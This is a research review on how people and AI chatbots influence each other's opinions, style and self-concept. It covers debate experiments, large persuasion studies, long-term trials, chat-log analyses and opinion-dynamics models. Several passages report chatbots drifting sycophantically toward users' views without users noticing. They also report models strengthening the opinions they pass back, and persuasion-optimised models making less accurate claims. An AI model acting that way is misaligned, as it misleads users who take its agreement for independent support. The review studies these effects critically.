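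Jiang and colleagues also report that personalization made both people and chatbots shift more, but the evidence for people is very weak. The averages of 0.87 and 0.93 are close, and people's net movement toward the chatbot was no larger with personalization. The person accounted for most of the narrowing between the two positions in 22 standard debates but only 14 personalized ones. Six people in the personalized group and one in the standard group moved so far that they traded positions with the chatbot, but these numbers are too small to prove much.

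The increase in the model's movement, from 1.19 to 1.48, is larger. But the researchers compared each group only with the control group, and with about 80 debates per group, a difference of that size could still be due to chance.

The published sample size of 259 also doesn't match the three groups, which have 83, 84 and 82 people after exclusions, or 249 in total. The detailed statistical tables fit 249, so 259 is probably a slip that doesn't affect the results.

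### Why the chatbot gave way

The prompts that Jiang and colleagues published gave the chatbot a strong initial stance but allowed it to change that stance "based on compelling points the user raises". A chatbot instructed to defend its position to the end would presumably have changed its stance less.

GPT-4o may also have been returning to its default behaviour. Suppose it would give a balanced answer about GPS trackers without instructions. The researchers assigned it a position at one end of the scale, and that instruction may have influenced its answers less as the conversation grew longer. On average, the model ended up closer to neutral but still on its assigned side. A model shifting toward the user's opinion would also move through these positions, so the result fits both explanations.

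Having the model argue both sides of the same topic with different people could help separate these causes. If it readily gave up one side but held on to the other, its default view would be the more likely cause. The experiment had only about three debates per topic, too few for this comparison. Another test would be to have the model debate someone who raises no objections and see whether it still drifts.

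Measurement error may also have added to the model's measured movement. The model rated its own final position, and in a sample of 50 final arguments, its rating exactly matched the reference rating (the majority view of two people and GPT-4.1) only 66% of the time. Because the model had started at the end of the scale, any error in its final rating could only look like movement toward the user. Such errors probably don't explain an average shift of more than a point, but they could make it look larger.

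In the transcripts, emotional appeals and personal stories seemed to move the model. About 40% of the emotional appeals preceded a shift in its position. In a debate about apps that sell location data, for example, one participant said that it felt "dystopian" to have every move sold, and the model replied that it understood the concern and shifted toward the participant's side. Ruth might therefore be more persuasive if she described one night cleaner's journey home than if she cited a traffic study.

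This part of the analysis is fairly unreliable, though. GPT-4.1 labelled the tactics, and a researcher who checked a sample of people's messages found that only 31 of the model's 61 labels were correct.

Participants and the chatbot both changed position less often as a debate went on, and the decline was steeper for participants. Participants noticed that the chatbot had moved closer to their views, but they seem to have underestimated by how much. Beyond the change the control group reported, they perceived the gap narrowing by 29% of the scale, while the ratings showed 44%. They also found the personalized chatbot no more sycophantic than the standard one. Users who don't notice how far an assistant has moved toward their view may mistake its agreement for independent support.

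### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied only changes in people's opinions, but on a far larger scale. In their study, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people of a set position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

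Conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Jiang and colleagues also used, shifted people's opinions by 8.6 points. The shift was 11.8 points with a March 2025 version, 10.5 with GPT-4.5 and 9.1 with Grok 3. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by about 7 points, so the effect of conversation was 41 to 52% larger. A month later, between 36 and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

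The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they asked different things of the model and measured change differently.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Start on the opposite side, but be open to good arguments | Persuade the person |
| Comparison group | Read an opposing statement | Had no persuasive conversation |
| Measure of human change | Size of the change in either direction | Average opinion, compared with the control group |
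| People per model or version | About 80 | Far more |
| Model's own position | Measured before and after | Fixed by the instructions |

Much of the contradiction disappears once direction is taken into account. A shift of 0.56 on a five-point scale is 14% of the scale's length, while the same version of GPT-4o moved people 8.6 points in the larger study. The smaller study's estimate is so imprecise that these figures are compatible. The model in the debates may have moved people about as much as a model that was trying to persuade them, even while its own position moved toward theirs.

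Much of the models' persuasive effect seems to come from factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. With the facts instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in an average conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other strategies. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

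These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now persuade people better than human experts can. However, Ruth's assistant normally isn't instructed to change her mind about the car charge, so these effects are better read as evidence of what a chatbot can do than of what happens in ordinary use.

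### What knowing the user adds

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. They tested three methods: giving models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, training models on conversations that came with personal details, and using those details to pick the most promising of several possible replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

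This effect is real but very small. On the five-point scale used in the debates, it would be less than 0.02 points, which is far too small for an experiment with 80 people in each group to detect. The debates could therefore have shown whether personalization makes a chatbot much more persuasive, but not whether it makes it slightly more persuasive.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* found a larger effect when people had to make a personal decision. In its experiment, 240 people ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The researchers chose companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order, hid the companies' names, and had the model argue for a ranking assigned in advance.

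For half of the participants, the model connected its arguments to their circumstances and values. It might mention their job or stage of life, or tell someone that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same. With this tailoring, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of moving further toward the model's ranking.

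Tailoring may have worked better here because participants had no existing opinion of the three anonymous companies, whereas many people already have a view on taxes or immigration. Personal circumstances are also more relevant to investing. A person's age and income are good reasons to choose one investment over another, but Ruth's age has no bearing on whether a charge would reduce traffic. If she asked whether to sell her car once the charge came in, facts about her life might give the assistant considerably more influence.

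Participants felt more influenced by the tailored arguments, but they didn't rate the assistant as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. A company that looked only at ratings would therefore miss the change in users' decisions.

Other findings on personalization are mixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* reviews research in which political messages written for a reader's profile were no more persuasive than general ones. It also covers short debates in which an AI with demographic information about its opponents changed their views more often than human debaters did. These systems all used personal information to persuade, whereas an assistant with a stored profile may just agree with its user more, as some of the memory experiments found.

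### An assistant that shares the user's opinion or manner

People trust an assistant more when it agrees with them, but it doesn't necessarily change their minds more. The 1,000 participants in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* talked with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five topics, such as whether space exploration is worth the money. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against. Participants found it more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved more toward its side when it disagreed.

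This is partly because users who already agree with their assistant have little room to move closer to it, as when Ruth and her assistant both oppose the charge. However, only 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale, so most could have become more extreme.

Another possible reason is that people who give a strong rating once often give a milder one the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. This looks like persuasion when the model disagrees with them, and like movement away from the model when it agrees. Every participant talked with the model, so there was no control group to measure how much of the difference arose this way. The average shift toward the model's side, about 0.2 on a five-point scale, is less affected because the two errors roughly cancel out.

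How persuasive an assistant seems is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes opinions. An assistant that agrees with Ruth might make her more confident in her opinion instead of changing it. Measuring the gap between their opinions would miss this effect because they started on the same side.

Matching the user's communication style seems to matter even less. The investment experiment tested this separately from the tailored arguments. For half of the participants, the model adjusted the length, tone, punctuation and hedging of its replies to suit their answers on a personality test. Someone who scored high on extraversion got energetic replies with exclamation marks and emojis, while the other half of the participants got plain statements in a flat tone. People noticed the match, but it didn't reliably change their choices and had no detectable effect on how much they trusted or liked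 the assistant.

This comparison had 120 people on each side, so it could have missed a small effect. The model also matched a personality profile, not the person's own words or sentence length. Even so, the result makes it less likely that an assistant gains much influence in a single conversation just by picking up its user's style. If Ruth's assistant is blunt with her, she may enjoy reading its answers more without finding its case for the charge more convincing.

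### Changes in how people describe themselves

Conversation may also affect how people see their own personality. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), 92 people in the United States rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%, before and after chatting with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money didn't matter. The others discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

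To get a profile of the assistant, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. They measured the distance between a person and the assistant by adding up the differences on all 20 traits:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{20} |s_i - a_i|$$

Here $s_i$ is the person's rating of themselves on trait $i$ and $a_i$ is the assistant's, with 100% counted as 1. After personal conversations, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83. It also fell after impersonal ones, from 4.55 to 4.38, but that change was not significant. Changes tended to be larger after longer conversations, although people who were enjoying themselves may have talked longer. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

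The participants who discussed personal topics also became slightly more like one another. The average distance between two of them fell from 5.32 to 5.07, as one would expect if they were all moving toward the same profile. The researchers measured the assistant's personality outside the conversations and treated it as fixed, so only the participants' profiles could change.

The change was small. A fall of 0.36 spread over 20 traits averages less than two percentage points per trait. Li and colleagues describe it as a short-term shift, though they think such shifts could persist and accumulate.

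It is also unclear whether people moved toward this assistant in particular. Everyone talked with the same GPT-4o, and 12 of the 20 traits were positive. If GPT-4o gave itself a flattering profile, a pleasant conversation about their hopes could move people closer to that profile by making them feel better about themselves. A friendly stranger or a different chatbot might have had the same effect. The impersonal conversations don't rule this out, because talking about cats gives people less reason to think about themselves.

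A stronger test would randomly assign people to assistants with different personalities and check whether each group's personality moved toward its assistant's. The experiment with 1,000 people randomly assigned participants to an extroverted or an introverted assistant, but it measured their own extroversion only before the conversation, not after.

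## What changes over weeks and months of use

Over several days of daily conversation, people confide more in a chatbot and become more willing to take its advice, whether or not it remembers them. Both changes could happen without the person and the assistant becoming more alike. Chat logs that cover several months suggest that most people keep writing to an assistant much as they did at the start. Some words that chatbots use unusually often have spread into published papers and even speech, but it is hard to tell how much of this comes from people changing their own language.

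### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ran their five-day trial to find out what personalization adds to repeated use. Each day, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes asking a chatbot for advice on topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. All of them had first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and lives. Chance then decided which chatbot they got:

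- The control group's chatbot started each day knowing nothing about them.
- The memory group's chatbot received a summary of their earlier conversations, which grew from day to day.
- The survey group's chatbot received the same summary of their questionnaire every day.

| Measure | Daily change in the control group | What personalization added |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | Nothing detectable |
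| How competent and useful it seemed | +0.14 each | Nothing detectable |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | A lower start in both groups, which the survey group partly made up |
| How intimate people found the conversation | +0.11 | Nothing detectable |
| Personal details counted in people's messages | +0.16 | A further +0.10 a day with memory |

(The last row is a count, and the others are rating points.)

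People in both personalized groups felt that the chatbot knew more about them. But personalization made little difference to most of what the researchers measured, including how creepy people found the chatbot and how much they regretted sharing information.

On the first day, people were almost as reluctant to take advice from the memory chatbot, which had nothing to remember yet, as the survey group was to take advice from its chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a system that already seems to know someone may come across as presumptuous, but that would not explain the memory chatbot's low start. They also mention another possible cause, the instructions on how to personalize, which both chatbots had that day. The survey group then closed about half of the gap by the fifth day.

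People seemed to reveal more about themselves when the assistant had memory, averaging 3.34 disclosures compared with 3.04 without it. They didn't describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed they were revealing more. The finding is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the difference just missed significance after correction. If the effect is real, an assistant with memory also has more information about the user to adapt to.

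After the five days, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. Those in the survey group remained comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that remembering yesterday's conversation makes a chatbot seem more human and therefore a better substitute for people. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing.

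Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the trend they shared came from talking with it. The topics also changed from day to day, and later ones may have invited more intimate answers. Above all, the researchers didn't measure whether participants' style or opinions converged with the chatbot's. Ruth could feel closer to her assistant every day without either of them starting to write or argue more like the other.

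### Four weeks with assistants that act like friends

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked with a version of the model Llama 3.1 for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions behaved like a friend, with jokes, apparent feelings and an interest in the user, while others were cold and formal. The researchers set how friendly each version was by directly changing the model's internal activity, so participants couldn't easily override it with their own instructions. They also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could see their earlier chats.

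In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because ratings fell for the friendly versions and rose for the cold ones. Yet people seemed to want conversations with the friendly versions more, even though they enjoyed them less. They were sadder when these conversations ended, and their sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

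These results also cast some doubt on how long the closeness in the DeepMind trial would last. People in that trial felt closer to the chatbot with each session. In the four-week trial, participants' sense that the model understood them and connected with them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the friendlier versions. The trials used different models and topics, so their results may not be comparable. But closeness could also rise for a few days and then fade, which a five-day trial would miss.

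Access to earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the trial, it did make people see the model more as a friend than as a tool.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined whom people prefer to talk to about personal issues. It drew on a 28-day trial of daily conversations with an AI, first reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The 981 participants' preferences shifted from people toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Two shorter experiments suggest that contact with an AI can cause such a shift. Participants chose between a person and an AI, but were randomly assigned to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Talking with the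 AI made them more willing to choose it afterward, whether or not they had chosen it at first.

A shift in whom people talk to could affect convergence, which none of these results measures. If Ruth takes her worries about the car charge to the assistant instead of a colleague, she reads more of its phrasing and hears fewer other views.

Long trials also lose participants, which can distort their results. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week study of a chatbot that coached people to be more active. Repeated use was associated with modestly better opinions of the chatbot, but 18 participants didn't complete all six weeks. If the people who liked it least left first, the average rating could rise without anyone changing their mind.

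### Whether users change or new users arrive

Chat logs have the opposite problem. New people keep joining, which can change the average even if no one's writing changes. If Ruth writes 10 words per sentence all year and Omar, who joins in June, writes 16, the average rises from 10 to 13.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 individual users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the three months before, so most of the rest were probably new users. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

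Individual users changed little. Their sentences got 6 to 10% longer, and the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by at most 2%. Changes across all users were about three times as large over the same period, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Frequent users also differed from occasional ones from their earliest conversations, so practice alone doesn't explain their longer and more complex requests. The clearest change was that individuals settled into routines, covering 10 to 30% fewer kinds of tasks and subjects by the end.

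An increase of 6 to 10% would lengthen Ruth's sentences from 10 words to about 11, slightly closer to those of an assistant that writes 22-word sentences. But Hicke and Tomlinson didn't compare users' sentences with Copilot's, and individual WildChat users' sentences didn't get longer.

This method could miss real influence in two ways. First, as Hicke and Tomlinson point out, users may change in different directions, and the average would hide it. If Ruth's sentences got longer while Omar's got shorter, both could be moving toward the assistant. Second, people may adapt very early. Hicke and Tomlinson cite work on WildChat by Zhu and colleagues, who conclude that users' habits of expression form within the first three to five conversations. For someone with 40 active days, the first quarter covers ten days. The average over those ten days would mostly hide any adjustment in the first few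 conversations, and the person would appear never to have changed.

When a study compares two years, the differences it finds may come from new users as well as from changes in existing ones. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, examined 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. The share of task requests that named the action, such as translating or summarizing, fell from 62.9% in 2023 to 48.0% in 2025. More people just pasted in a text or typed a fragment, such as "to English" instead of "translate this to English". The drop was partly because more of the 2025 prompts came from the middle of a conversation, but the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%. The share of requests with markers of politeness, such as "please", fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

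Šekrst and Karlić think people have learned how much ChatGPT can work out for itself. They also accept that the users of 2025 may be different people from the earlier ones, and the Copilot results make that a serious possibility. Either way, this isn't convergence in style, since fragments without a "please" are less like a chatbot's full, courteous sentences.

### One learner over seven weeks

Analyses of a single user show the same movement away from the assistant's style. In *Co-Adaptation in Human–Machine Interaction*, Massaro and Beccia summarize several analyses of a graduate student, a learner of English, who used ChatGPT for seven weeks while studying scientific writing. At first both wrote formally and politely. The gap between their styles widened over time as the student's messages became shorter and more casual and lost their closing remarks, while ChatGPT kept its formal, upbeat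 tone.

The student and ChatGPT stayed on the same topics week after week, mostly ones the student had chosen. They also shared particular words and constructions, but these tended to fade after a session. ChatGPT had no memory of earlier weeks, so only the student could have carried a phrase from one week to the next. An assistant with memory might have behaved differently.

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chen and Ostolaza (2025) used software that counts types of words to score the same messages on how analytical they were and how spontaneous and open they seemed. The student's and ChatGPT's scores moved closer in some weeks, especially around the fifth, and then apart again. In the fifth week, the student kept correcting ChatGPT's account of how to write an introduction until it matched the one from the lecture.

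Chen and Ostolaza link such corrections to the brief convergence. But the scores varied widely from message to message. The student's spontaneity score averaged 39, with a typical spread of about 42, so the weekly averages could easily have converged by chance.

### What carries over into unassisted language

How people write to an assistant is weak evidence of how they write elsewhere. A user may type fragments into the chat and still send her sister full sentences. Only samples written without the assistant's help can show whether someone's own language has changed.

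Suppose the word "underscore" starts to appear in Ruth's memos. If the assistant wrote those sentences, the word should be missing from what she writes alone. If she picked it up from the assistant, it should appear in what she writes alone too. If the word is spreading among transport planners, colleagues who have never used an assistant should also be using it, perhaps since before ChatGPT existed. These explanations can overlap, because Ruth may learn the word from a colleague who learned it from an assistant.

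Most studies of scientific vocabulary can't separate these explanations, because they examine only the published text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Kobak and colleagues found that a small set of words rose sharply in biomedical abstracts in 2023 and 2024. Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024, up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of changes made by a language model. At that rate, a good part of the new vocabulary probably came directly from the models.

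Kosch and colleagues analysed 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 from CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. The peak was nearly the same in papers that never mentioned language models, so it didn't come only from authors quoting chatbots.

A rise and fall this fast doesn't look like a habit that thousands of researchers had acquired. By early 2024 it was widely known that ChatGPT used certain words unusually often, and Geng and Trotta found that several of them then became rarer. Researchers may have started deleting "delve", or newer models may have used it less. But "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23, which could be because researchers were still editing with AI or because they now use the word themselves.

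### Older trends in scientific writing

CHI papers also became harder to read, but the timing suggests that ChatGPT did not start the change. Words began getting longer around 2021 or 2022, while the papers for 2024 were the first for which researchers could have used such tools widely. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models accelerated a change that was already under way. A standard score for reading ease fell by 24% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, more than in any earlier comparison of this kind in the conference's history.

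New research topics can't explain all of this. A program given only the function words of two papers, one from just before 2024 and one from after, could identify the later paper about 86% of the time. For papers from either side of 2014, it was right only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among other changes, "of" became less common, perhaps because phrases like "adaptation of the user interface" were giving way to "user interface adaptation".

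Kosch and colleagues found no evidence that the papers had become more uniform. They based this partly on the finding that each paper's vocabulary had grown more varied, which is weak evidence because papers with varied vocabularies can still resemble one another. Their count of four-word phrases that occur in more than one paper is a better test. The share of such phrases stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose slightly to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026, when AI use was presumably at its highest.

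As with Copilot, new arrivals complicate the comparison. The conference published 746 papers in 2021 and 1,703 in 2026, and the researchers didn't compare the same authors before and after. Some of the change may come from new authors who had always written differently.

### Words in speech

Speech is better evidence than writing of changes in people's own language, because an assistant rarely talks for them. According to Kosch and colleagues, a study by Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favours became more frequent in spontaneous academic talk on podcasts. Yakura and colleagues estimated how often the words would have been used without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, which combines comparison data to match the trend before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the frequency of the words rose above that estimate.

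This is the strongest evidence here that some of these words have entered people's own language. It is unlikely that AI wrote what the speakers said, and the synthetic control makes an ordinary trend a less likely explanation. However, the finding doesn't show that speakers copied their own assistants, since someone who has never opened ChatGPT can pick up "delve" from papers or other podcasts. It also covers only a few words, which a person can start using without otherwise changing how they talk.

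### A finding that disappeared on Reddit

Some apparent convergence comes from how it is measured. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) withdrew a finding published three months earlier. The original paper reported that conservative users of the forum r/AskConservatives began to write more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while left-leaning users did not. It drew on six million comments that 37,231 people posted there and in r/AskALiberal between 2019 and 2025, and the result passed several statistical checks.

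The problem was that Liu's measure of similarity depended on the length of the comments. Liu used a language model to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and calculated how similar the lists were for pairs of comments from the same month. The method averaged over all the words in a comment. In a long comment, averaging hides much of what is distinctive, so long comments look more alike than short ones regardless of topic. When Liu cut the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10, their average similarity fell from 0.968 to 0.904, a change eight times as large as the effect in the original paper.

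Conservatives' comments in r/AskConservatives shrank from about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022, and then the decline levelled off. The comments seemed to become more diverse as they shrank, and this apparent trend slowed when the shrinking did, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. When Liu replaced each comment with a random one of the same length, the diversity curve was almost identical to the original (a correlation of 0.97).

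For the new analysis, Liu used a model better suited to comparing meanings and sorted all comments into five bands by length, from 15 words or fewer to more than 86. The new measure compares comments only within a band and gives each band equal weight:

$$H = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} h_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the average similarity between comments in band $k$. If people start to write shorter comments, more comments fall into the lower bands, but that alone doesn't change $H$.

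With this measure, the jump among conservatives shrank from 0.96 to 0.13 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The data are still consistent with a jump of up to about 0.48, half the original estimate. Liu also tested more than two thousand other dates as the turning point. The difference between right and left was larger at the release of ChatGPT than at about 60% of them, so that date did not stand out. But this comparison could have detected only a very large difference, so the result for conservatives alone is more informative.

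Some results still depended on the starting year. When Liu began the series in 2021 instead of 2019, comments in r/AskConservatives became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but the increase was larger among left-leaning users than among conservatives. Whatever caused this affected the whole forum, and Liu found that similarity there also changed with political news and with who was posting.

The most useful test of personal change compared authors with themselves over time. For each month, Liu measured how close an author's comments were to those of everyone else in the same group. If AI had been making people write more alike, authors who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release should have become more typical. In three of the four groups they became very slightly less typical, and conservatives in r/AskConservatives showed no detectable change. Newcomers, who wrote 73% of the later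 comments in that forum, were slightly more alike than established authors, so a researcher who didn't track individual authors could have mistaken the newcomers' arrival for a change in individuals.

The original paper's table of 62,240 monthly observations of authors does not show how any individual changed, although it had seemed to. Liu discovered that every author in a group had received the group's score for that month, so the table contained only 84 different monthly observations, repeated many times.

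The reanalysis doesn't rule out that assistants change how people write. Nobody knows which of these commenters used one, and many people may see no need for help with a short forum comment. The new measure also captures meaning more than style, so it could miss the spread of certain words or a more polished tone.

Left-leaning and conservative users did come to write more alike, but before ChatGPT was released. The distance between their average comments in r/AskConservatives fell by almost 90% between 2019 and 2022, with most of the drop by 2021, and then stayed flat. Liu doesn't know why the two sides converged. If the study had compared only 2019 with 2025, it would have found a large convergence, and ChatGPT would have looked like the obvious cause because it was released between those years.

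## How small mutual influences add up

One conversation may hardly change Ruth's view of the car charge, but she may have hundreds in a year. A simple model can show where so many small changes would lead. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from real users or assistants.

The model follows earlier research on how opinions change in groups. In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them until they agree. In Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 version, people can stay partly attached to an opinion of their own, so disagreement can last, as *HINTS* (2025) summarizes.

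### Where the two would meet

Suppose that 0 stands for Ruth's view in January and 10 for the balanced answer the assistant gives by default. In each round, Ruth moves a fraction $a$ of the gap between them and the assistant a fraction $b$:

$$u' = u + a(m-u), \qquad m' = m + b(u-m)$$

Here $u$ is Ruth's position, $m$ is the assistant's, and the dashes mark their positions one round later. With $a$ = 0.02 and $b$ = 0.30, Ruth moves from 0 to 0.2 in the first round and the assistant from 10 to 7. The gap keeps shrinking by 32% a round until they meet at

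$$\frac{b\,u_0 + a\,m_0}{a+b} = \frac{0.30 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 10}{0.32} = 0.625$$

Ruth has covered one sixteenth of the distance and the assistant the rest.

Some evidence suggests that language models are easily swayed. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), groups of language models discussed an issue, and their opinions mostly changed as these classical models predict. Their average susceptibility to the others' opinions was over 80%. But no people took part, and the debates between people and GPT-4o suggest a less extreme imbalance. If the assistant covered about two thirds of the distance, as GPT-4o did in the standard debates, Ruth would end at 3.3 instead of 0.625.

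### When the assistant returns to its default

So far, the assistant has stayed wherever the last round left it. Without memory, it would start the next conversation at 10 again, while Ruth would start at 0.625. If each conversation lasts until they agree, she covers another sixteenth of the remaining distance every time:

| Conversations | Ruth's position afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 5.1 |
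| 20 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 9.6 |

The assistant moves 15 times as far as Ruth in every conversation, yet she ends up at its default. Researchers who studied any one conversation would conclude that the assistant did nearly all the adapting. But if they measured Ruth's opinion and the assistant's default in January and again later, they would conclude that only Ruth had changed. So we can't infer who moves more over months from the finding that chatbots adapt more within a conversation.

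Ruth drifts all the way only because nothing pulls her back to her own view. In reality she has reasons for it, and colleagues who remind her of them. Both sides can therefore have an anchor:

$$u' = u + a(m-u) + k(u_0-u)$$

$$m' = m + b(u-m) + c(d-m)$$

Here $k$ is the strength of Ruth's attachment to her original view, and $c$ is the strength of the assistant's return to its default $d$. This return is now a steady pull in every round instead of a sudden reset. With $k$ = 0.02 and $c$ = 0.10, Ruth settles at 2 and the assistant at 4. In each round after that, Ruth moves 0.04 toward the assistant and 0.04 back, and the assistant's two movements also cancel out. They have become more alike, but a gap of 2 remains. Without Ruth's attachment to her original view, both would end at 10.

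This compromise lasts only while Ruth's anchor stays fixed. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's model in which people start each discussion with the opinions they held at the end of the last. If Ruth got used to her new view every few months and it became her anchor, she would settle at 2, then 3.6, then 4.9, and eventually near 10.

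### What memory and updates change

A note about Ruth's opinion lets the assistant start the next conversation closer to her, which in this model means a weaker return to its default. With everything else the same, the results are:

| Return to default ($c$) | Ruth settles at | Assistant settles at | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (little memory) | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
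| 0.02 (extensive memory) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

With more memory, Ruth drifts less from her original view toward the model's default, but only because the assistant no longer presents much that differs from what she already thinks. A temporary chat has the opposite effect, because the assistant answers from its default of 10 again.

The default can change when the company replaces the model. If it drops from 10 to 4, Ruth and the assistant eventually settle at 0.8 and 1.6 instead of 2 and 4. The assistant could get there within days, while Ruth could take much longer. An update can also change how readily the model adapts or how much it uses its notes, and users may not hear about it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, reports differences in the same "model" at different times.

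### Does drift in models level off?

With anchors on both sides, the assistant's position should level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Drift No More?*, though they studied how far models drift from their instructions, not toward a user. At each turn, they compared a model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, their fixed reference.

In one task, two Llama models and a Qwen model rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to use exactly three bullet points and an academic tone, while new requests pushed them to be more conversational. In another task, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. The models' difference from GPT-4.1 went up and down but didn't keep growing. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal twice reduced this difference by 6 to 12% on average.

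Dongre and colleagues argue that something pulls the models back. They fitted a line relating the size of the difference at one turn to how much it changed by the next. For the two Llama models without reminders, the slopes were about −1.0 and −1.4, so a large difference tended to shrink. But random variation around a fixed level would also produce a slope of −1, because a more ordinary value usually follows an unusually high one. In the model of Ruth and her assistant, where the return is gradual, the assistant's corresponding slope would be −0.4 (with $b$ = 0.30 and $c$ = 0.10).

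The tests therefore give better evidence for a stable level than for a gradual pull toward it. They were also short and involved no people. In real chats, how closely ChatGPT matched its users' style also stayed level over ten turns. Individual Copilot users' writing changed little over months, which would fit either a small $a$ or a strong anchor.

### When the assistant strengthens a view

Adding anchors produces a compromise, but only if the assistant passes Ruth's view back as she expressed it. Suppose instead that it makes her view 40% stronger each time. On a new scale, where 0 is neutral and 1 is Ruth's present opposition to the charge, the assistant answers at 1.4. If Ruth moves 5% of the way toward that answer, her opposition becomes

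$$1 + 0.05 \times (1.4 - 1) = 1.02$$

The user's opinion grows 2% stronger each round, so after 50 rounds it is 2.7 times as strong. By then the assistant answers at 3.8, and the gap between the two has widened from 0.4 to 1.1. This is escalation, because both move in the same direction instead of meeting between their starting positions.

A strong enough anchor can stop this growth. If Ruth also moves 4% of the way back to her original view each round, her opposition levels off at 2. If she moves back only 1% of the way, it keeps growing, though a real opinion scale has a limit.

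Models sometimes exaggerate the opinions they pass on. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT models strengthened opinions in both directions, Claude mainly strengthened negative ones, and Llama shifted all opinions downward. When the simulated agents were easily swayed, a one-sided distortion accumulated until they agreed confidently on a wrong answer. The distortion did little damage when the agents stayed attached to their first opinion. Human readers also found political paragraphs somewhat more extreme when AI had helped write them.

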